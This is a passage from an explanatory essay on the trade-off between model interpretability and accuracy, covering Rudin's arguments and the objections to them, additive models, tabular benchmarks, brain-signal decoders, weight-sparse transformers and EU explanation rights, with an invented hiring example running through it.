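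A 500-token answer requires 500 forward passes. In the invented job application, suppose a career-gap feature affects only the choice between "strong" and "weak", and suppressing it would raise the chance of "strong" from 0.7 to 0.8. The overall chance of a yes would then rise from 59% to 66%. But even a perfect explanation of the forward pass that produced the verdict would leave out the career gap, because the feature acted only in the earlier pass that chose between the two words. Attribution scores for the verdict may go mostly to the word "strong" for the same reason.

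To measure the feature's full effect, researchers would have to suppress it in every forward pass, generate many complete answers, and compare them with answers from the unchanged model. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 59% and 66% requires about 750 answers with the feature suppressed and 750 without. If a second autoencoder divided the career-gap feature into three features, suppressing any one might have a smaller effect, and the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with all three suppressed together.

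## Whether interpretable models perform worse

An employer could avoid most of this work by using a model that people can follow directly, such as the points system that gives two points for a licence and one for each year of experience. The usual objection is that a model this simple will make worse decisions.

### What a constraint can cost

Let F be all the models a developer could train for a task, and G the smaller set that people can follow. If L(f) is a model's error rate, the cost of interpretability is

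min L(f) over G − min L(f) over F

Every model in G is also in F, so this cost can't be negative. It is zero when one of the best models is interpretable.

Developers minimise the error on past data and hope for a low error on new data. Suppose a developer has records of 100 applicants. A large model memorises them and gets all 100 right, while the points system gets 82 right. On new applicants, the large model might be right 74% of the time and the points system 80%. The constraint made the fit to the old data worse but the predictions better, because it limited how many chance patterns the model could memorise. With a million records, memorising would be harder, and the large model might well predict better.

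Interpretability is usually a matter of degree, so developers can also put a price on complexity. Rudin gives a version for rule lists and decision trees, which minimises

(share of training examples the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

With λ = 0.01, each extra rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. Three rules with a 33% error rate have a penalized error of 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36, and ten rules with a 30% error rate have one of 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so the software selects the three rules.

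### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. Software called CORELS produced a rule list that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of these conditions:

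- aged 18 to 20 and male
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- more than three prior offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS and an interpretable model had similar rates of true and false positives. COMPAS is a weak comparison because experts designed it by hand rather than producing it with a standard learning algorithm. But Rudin also reports that interpretable models predict reoffending about as well as standard machine learning methods do. Interpretable models also matched black boxes in a 2018 competition on credit data from the company FICO, which asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it.

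Rudin's general argument is about what she calls the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report of a talk she gave in April 2026, adds that she expects large sets because many outcomes are partly random. Suppose that 30% of people with a certain age and record are arrested again, and that nothing else in the data helps to predict which ones. No model can be right about more than 70% of the group. A model that divides the group further, by postcode or employer, will only fit noise.

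Limited data makes the set of models that seem about equally accurate even larger. On 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a developer often can't tell which of several models is best.

Rudin also argues that explaining a black box is a poor substitute for using an interpretable model. An explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody knows which. Complicated models also lead to clerical mistakes. If a form has 130 entries, each with a 1% chance of error, it has about a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake.

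She adds that a readable model can end up more accurate, because it helps people see what is wrong with the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, correcting the data and training again. This is a real advantage of the whole process, but it doesn't show that the final interpretable model would beat a black box trained on the same corrected data.

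The 2026 talk includes a case where the simpler model did perform worse. Rudin's team examined a black-box model that predicts breast cancer from mammograms years in advance, and found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast. They built a much simpler model around this asymmetry, and it performed "nearly as well". The team also learned about a warning sign that doctors had not previously recognised.

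### Objections to Rudin's argument

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, state the trade-off as the claim that, for some real-world tasks, better performance necessarily means less explainability. Rudin denies that this is true of every task, so both could be right. They disagree about how common such tasks are.

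The Rashomon argument assumes that the sets are usually large and that large sets contain simple models. Crook and colleagues find no rigorous support for either assumption. A set could contain thousands of good models that are all unreadable. Like Lipton, they point out that a decision tree can grow too large for anyone to follow.

Finding a good simple model may also be slow, even if one exists. Suppose a developer has 100 possible yes-or-no conditions and wants an ordered list of three rules, each with its own prediction, plus a default for everyone else. There are about 15.5 million such lists, and about 580 billion with five rules. Computer scientists have proved that problems of this type, including the search for an optimal decision tree, are hard in the worst case. Rudin agrees, but real problems can be easier than the worst case. CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in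 under a minute by proving that it could skip most of the possibilities.

Crook and colleagues therefore add development time to the trade-off. They argue that on some tasks, improving performance within a fixed development time reduces explainability, but more time can improve both. They also argue that if one team spends six months designing features for a simple model, a fair comparison would give another team six months to analyze a black box. Rudin answers that high-stakes decisions justify the extra effort of designing a simple model, and Crook and colleagues largely accept this. They also think she underrates explanation methods that use a network's internals, partly because some heat maps pass the random-weights test, though passing is only modest evidence for these methods.

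Their strongest objection is that data can contain hidden patterns, complicated combinations of inputs that help prediction but have no simple description. Before deep learning, researchers spent decades designing features for images and language by hand, with poor results. Networks that learned their own features did far better. Almost anyone can recognise a cat, but nobody has managed to write down how in terms of pixels. Rudin's examples mostly come from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. In those cases, people have done much of the work of designing features before the model is trained.

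### Models that add up separate curves

Interpretable models for tables don't have to be as crude as three rules. A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

f(x) = β_0 + Σ_j f_j(x_j)

Here β_0 is a starting value and f_j is the curve for feature j. To predict a probability, the software applies the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), to the total, f. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) places these models at the top of a family that also contains scoring systems and linear models, in which every curve is a straight line.

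Suppose a hiring model starts at −1. Having a licence adds 1.5 and not having one subtracts 1.5. The curve for experience is −1 at zero years, 0.8 at five years and 0.3 at fifteen.

| Applicant | Total | Chance of an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Licence, 5 years | −1 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 79% |
| No licence, 5 years | −1 − 1.5 + 0.8 = −1.7 | 15% |
| Licence, 15 years | −1 + 1.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 69% |

These sums are the model's actual computation, so they represent it faithfully. Plotting the curve for experience also shows that it falls after five years. The employer may want to know why, since a model that gives lower scores for long experience may in effect be penalizing older applicants.

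The basic form can't represent one feature changing the effect of another. The earlier model gave an interview probability of 0.1 with neither licence nor experience, 0.3 with only the licence, 0.2 with only the experience and 0.8 with both. An additive model that fits the first three values exactly predicts 0.49 for the fourth. Many modern versions fix this by adding terms for selected pairs of features. But 20 features make 190 possible pairs, and each pair needs a surface instead of a curve.

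*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, calls additive models highly interpretable if they are "adequately simple", but warns that predictions with more than two possible outcomes are difficult to interpret even in fairly simple models. If the employer sorts people into "interview", "reserve list" and "reject", each feature has three curves, one for each outcome. The "interview" curve might rise with experience, yet more experience could still make an interview less likely if the "reserve list" curve rises faster.

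### How large the gap is on tables

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They used 68,500 training runs to search for good settings, and also judged how readable the additive models' plots were. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. A Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of a smaller study, with five additive models, six others and 12 datasets, similarly describes the additive models' results as competitive.

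Interpretable models can also be accurate, but black boxes could still be somewhat better on average. *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark for tabular data, allows a rough estimate of the difference. It includes the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees. Elo is a rating borrowed from chess, and improvability is how much lower the best method's error is than a given method's, averaged across datasets.

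| Model | Settings | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM (additive) | Default | 1202 | 16.0% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | Default | 1432 | 9.0% |
| EBM (additive) | Tuned, several versions combined | 1292 | 14.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | Tuned, several versions combined | 1532 | 8.3% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | Tuned, several versions combined | 1569 | 6.4% |

A difference of 240 Elo points means that LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets. Elo measures how often a method wins, not by how much, so the last column gives a better idea of the size of the difference. If the EBM has an error of 0.200 on a typical dataset, the best method's error is about 0.171 and LightGBM's about 0.187. For an employer with 10,000 applicants, the difference of 1.3 percentage points between the EBM and LightGBM would mean 130 extra mistakes. The tuned EBM was also the best method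 on one dataset, so the average can't be used to predict how the methods will compare on a particular dataset.

Black boxes for tables have improved since then. The newest are tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on a huge number of tables and predict new rows of a table given its existing rows as input. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, while XGBoost averaged 0.828. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.010 to 0.047. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), by TabPFN's developers, reports that every method in TabArena's current top ten is either a tabular foundation model or a heavily optimised system that automatically chooses and combines models.

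Kruschel and colleagues first released their results in September 2024, before most of this progress. The progress also affects Rudin's argument, because a Rashomon set contains the models that score within a chosen margin of the best available score. She suggests using the accuracy of boosted decision trees as the reference. With a margin of 0.01, a simple model that scores 0.82 is in the set if the best score is XGBoost's 0.828, but not if it is TabPFN's 0.854. Rudin could reply that much of the data in criminal justice and lending is too noisy for any new model to gain much, which is plausible but needs checking for each task.

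### Decoding movements from brain signals

Brain–machine interfaces use decoders to turn the activity of brain cells into movements of a cursor or robotic arm for people with paralysis. Temmar, Willsey and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the benefits of artificial neural networks over linear approaches*, note that nonlinear decoders have recently outperformed the best linear ones, which are simpler.

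One of those simpler methods is the Kalman filter. At every moment it predicts the next movement from the last one, then corrects the prediction with the new brain signal:

new estimate = prediction + K × (what the signal indicates − prediction)

K sets how much weight the filter gives the signal. If the filter predicts a speed of 10 and the signal indicates 20, the new estimate is 12 with K = 0.2 and 18 with K = 0.8. In the standard filter, K soon settles at a fixed value.

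Cubillos, Revach and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the trade-off between deep-learning and explainable models for brain-machine interfaces*, studied KalmanNet, which keeps this formula but uses a neural network to choose K at every moment. They found that it relied more on the brain signal to start a movement. They then built an ordinary Kalman filter that used the same strategy without a neural network, and it approached state-of-the-art performance. Much of the gap therefore came from a strategy that the simpler model had lacked, and that researchers found by studying the more complex one. Cubillos and colleagues also report that KalmanNet, like other deep-learning decoders, generalised poorly, and that it performed worse with kinds of noise absent from its training data.

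*An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding* presents another decoder, MINT, which is interpretable and built on different assumptions about how brain activity is organised. MINT reversed the usual ranking by beating more flexible machine learning methods in 37 of 42 comparisons, and it beat other interpretable methods in all of them. The other interpretable methods may therefore have lost to the flexible ones because their assumptions were wrong, rather than because they were interpretable. This is Rudin's point that a researcher who understands a hidden pattern can often build it into a simple model. Finding suitable assumptions took years of neuroscience, which is Crook and colleagues' point about time.

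### Why language is different

Nobody has found an equivalent of MINT for language. The most transparent language model is a table of how often each token follows the previous one. Anyone can look up a prediction and see the counts behind it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this table has 2.5 billion entries and still can't connect a verb with a subject three words earlier. A table based on the previous two tokens has 125 trillion entries. Tables based on more tokens would become too big to read long before they could represent a paragraph, and almost all their entries would be empty because nobody has written those sequences.

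The Rashomon argument is also weaker here. Text is noisy because many next words are acceptable, but developers have trillions of tokens to train and test on. A difference in accuracy too small to detect in a sample of 1,000 defendants is easy to measure in a billion tokens. Crook and colleagues suggest that larger language models do better because they learn subtle dependencies that are hard to state simply. If so, there may be no short description of what they do.

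The realistic options are to make the network itself easier to read, or to make part of the computation readable.

### Networks with most of their weights set to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took the first option in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. At OpenAI, they trained small language models on Python code and forced almost all of the weights to be zero. A zero weight means no connection, so each neuron can exchange information with only a few others. This makes it harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

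The training works like this:

1. Start with a normal network in which every weight can be non-zero.
2. After each training step, keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero.
3. Gradually lower the number of weights to keep. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 survives.

The researchers also limited activity, so that about a quarter of the values at each point in the network could be non-zero.

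To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text in code with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, software searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with every other part frozen at its average activity. This circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The score was the number of connections in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

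Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the text is about to end, a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The researchers are confident that this is how the model does the task. The parts involved have 41 connections in total, so most serve other purposes.

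A second circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, led to a testable prediction. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, so the model should wrongly close only one. The model did fail on long lists in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because it predicted mistakes that nobody had looked for.

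These circuits are favourable cases because the researchers chose three tasks that looked simple. They spent about a day on each. Even among these, the bracket circuit is much messier than the one for quotation marks, with 283 connections from its six main channels to the rest of the network and another 1,217 from parts left out of the description. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

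Making a model sparser without changing its size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Using a larger model can reduce this trade-off. A million non-zero weights give each neuron 1,000 connections if the model has 1,000 neurons, but only 100 if it has 10,000. When Gao and colleagues widened the models without adding non-zero weights, both the predictions and the interpretability score improved. They have not managed to sustain this beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

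The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Better software could remove some of this inefficiency, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones, and that it will be infeasible to train a leading model this way. They hope instead to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and to learn which patterns to look for in larger models.

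They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating that change into the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more likely to produce the other type of quotation mark. A second example worked less well. The bridges are similar to sparse autoencoders, so they may have some of the same problems.

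A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tried to explain single weights. It found that people can make sense of a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. The paper also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable. If only one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, the zeros alone make 99.9% of the weights interpretable, so the share of non-zero weights that are interpretable is a more useful measure.

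### Building named concepts into a network

A different design makes only one layer readable. Each unit in this layer stands for a named concept, and the rest of the network has to compute its output from those units. A hiring model might have units for "has a licence", "career gap" and "relevant experience". People could then read the units' values and change one to see how the output changes.

Rudin describes a related design for images. The network learns typical parts of each class, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow, and classifies a new photograph by adding up its similarities to these parts. She reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were built from. The sum is easy to follow, but an ordinary network still computes the similarities, so a reader can see that two bird heads match but not why.

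Text contains more information than any list of concepts can capture. If a language model has to pass everything through 1,000 named units, it loses whatever the list leaves out, such as the exact spelling of the applicant's name. Designers can add a second, unnamed channel to carry the rest. This protects performance, but the unnamed channel could also carry information about the career gap, and then changing the "career gap" unit would not remove the gap's influence. A model that relies mostly on the unnamed channel could lose little performance on benchmarks, so a convincing test would also report performance with that channel switched off.

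### How the measure of interpretability changes the answer

There is usually an agreed measure of performance but not of interpretability. Rudin mocks a well-known diagram from the US defence research agency DARPA that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The axes have no units, and the diagram isn't based on data.

Schneider, Bischl and Thomas measure interpretability for tabular models in three ways: how few features a model uses, how few of those features interact, and how few have effects that change direction. They treat these as separate goals and search for models that offer different compromises between them and performance. Two invented hiring models show why it matters which one people use:

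| Model | Features | Interactions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | All three features interact | 78% |
| B | 20 | None | 81% |

A is more interpretable if we count features, but the employer gives up three points of accuracy by choosing it. If we count interactions instead, B is both more interpretable and more accurate, so there is no trade-off. Neither count shows which model a recruiter would understand better, and someone would have to test that by asking recruiters to predict what each model does.

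The same problem affects the evidence on additive models. The accuracy gap is small on most tabular datasets if a model with 20 curves and a few dozen surfaces counts as interpretable. Lipton's strict test, which requires a person to work through every calculation, would rule out many of these models and leave shorter, probably less accurate ones. Gao and colleagues say that circuit size doesn't fully capture what people mean by interpretability either.

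How well interpretable models appear to perform also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Gao and colleagues compared models with equal ability and found that the interpretable ones needed far more computing power. With equal computing power, the interpretable ones would have been much less able. The same disadvantage could therefore be reported as "our interpretable model matches the ordinary one" or "our interpretable model is far behind".

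### What European law requires

Some employers and lenders in Europe have to explain their decisions whichever model they use. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check, and she wanted to know how the check had worked.

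The court decided that she could demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

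Rudin complained in 2018 that the GDPR left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful. The phrase "actually applied" partly answers this, since a merely plausible story wouldn't describe what the company did. Article 86 of the AI Act requires an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This includes what people did with the model's output, which no method for explaining a network can show.

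A points system easily meets the court's standard. The employer can write, "You scored four points and needed five. A licence would have given you two more." With a black box, the employer can give a more reliable answer by rerunning the model on a changed application than by listing SHAP scores. But Rudin has reservations about telling people which change would have reversed a decision, because the smallest such change is not the same for everyone. One applicant may easily reduce a debt by $1,000, while another may find it impossible.

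If the model samples its answers, one rerun isn't enough. Suppose an applicant without a licence is offered an interview in 10% of runs, and the same application with a licence is successful in 80%. The employer can truthfully say that the licence would have made an interview much more likely. Whether it would have changed the original result depends on the random numbers used in that run, which most employers have not kept. The court's case was about a credit score, and its judgment doesn't cover decisions that might change when the model is rerun.

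Rudin suggests going further than a duty to explain, by banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, she proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Under that requirement, an employer that screens applications with a language model would have to test the points system on the same applicants and publish both results.
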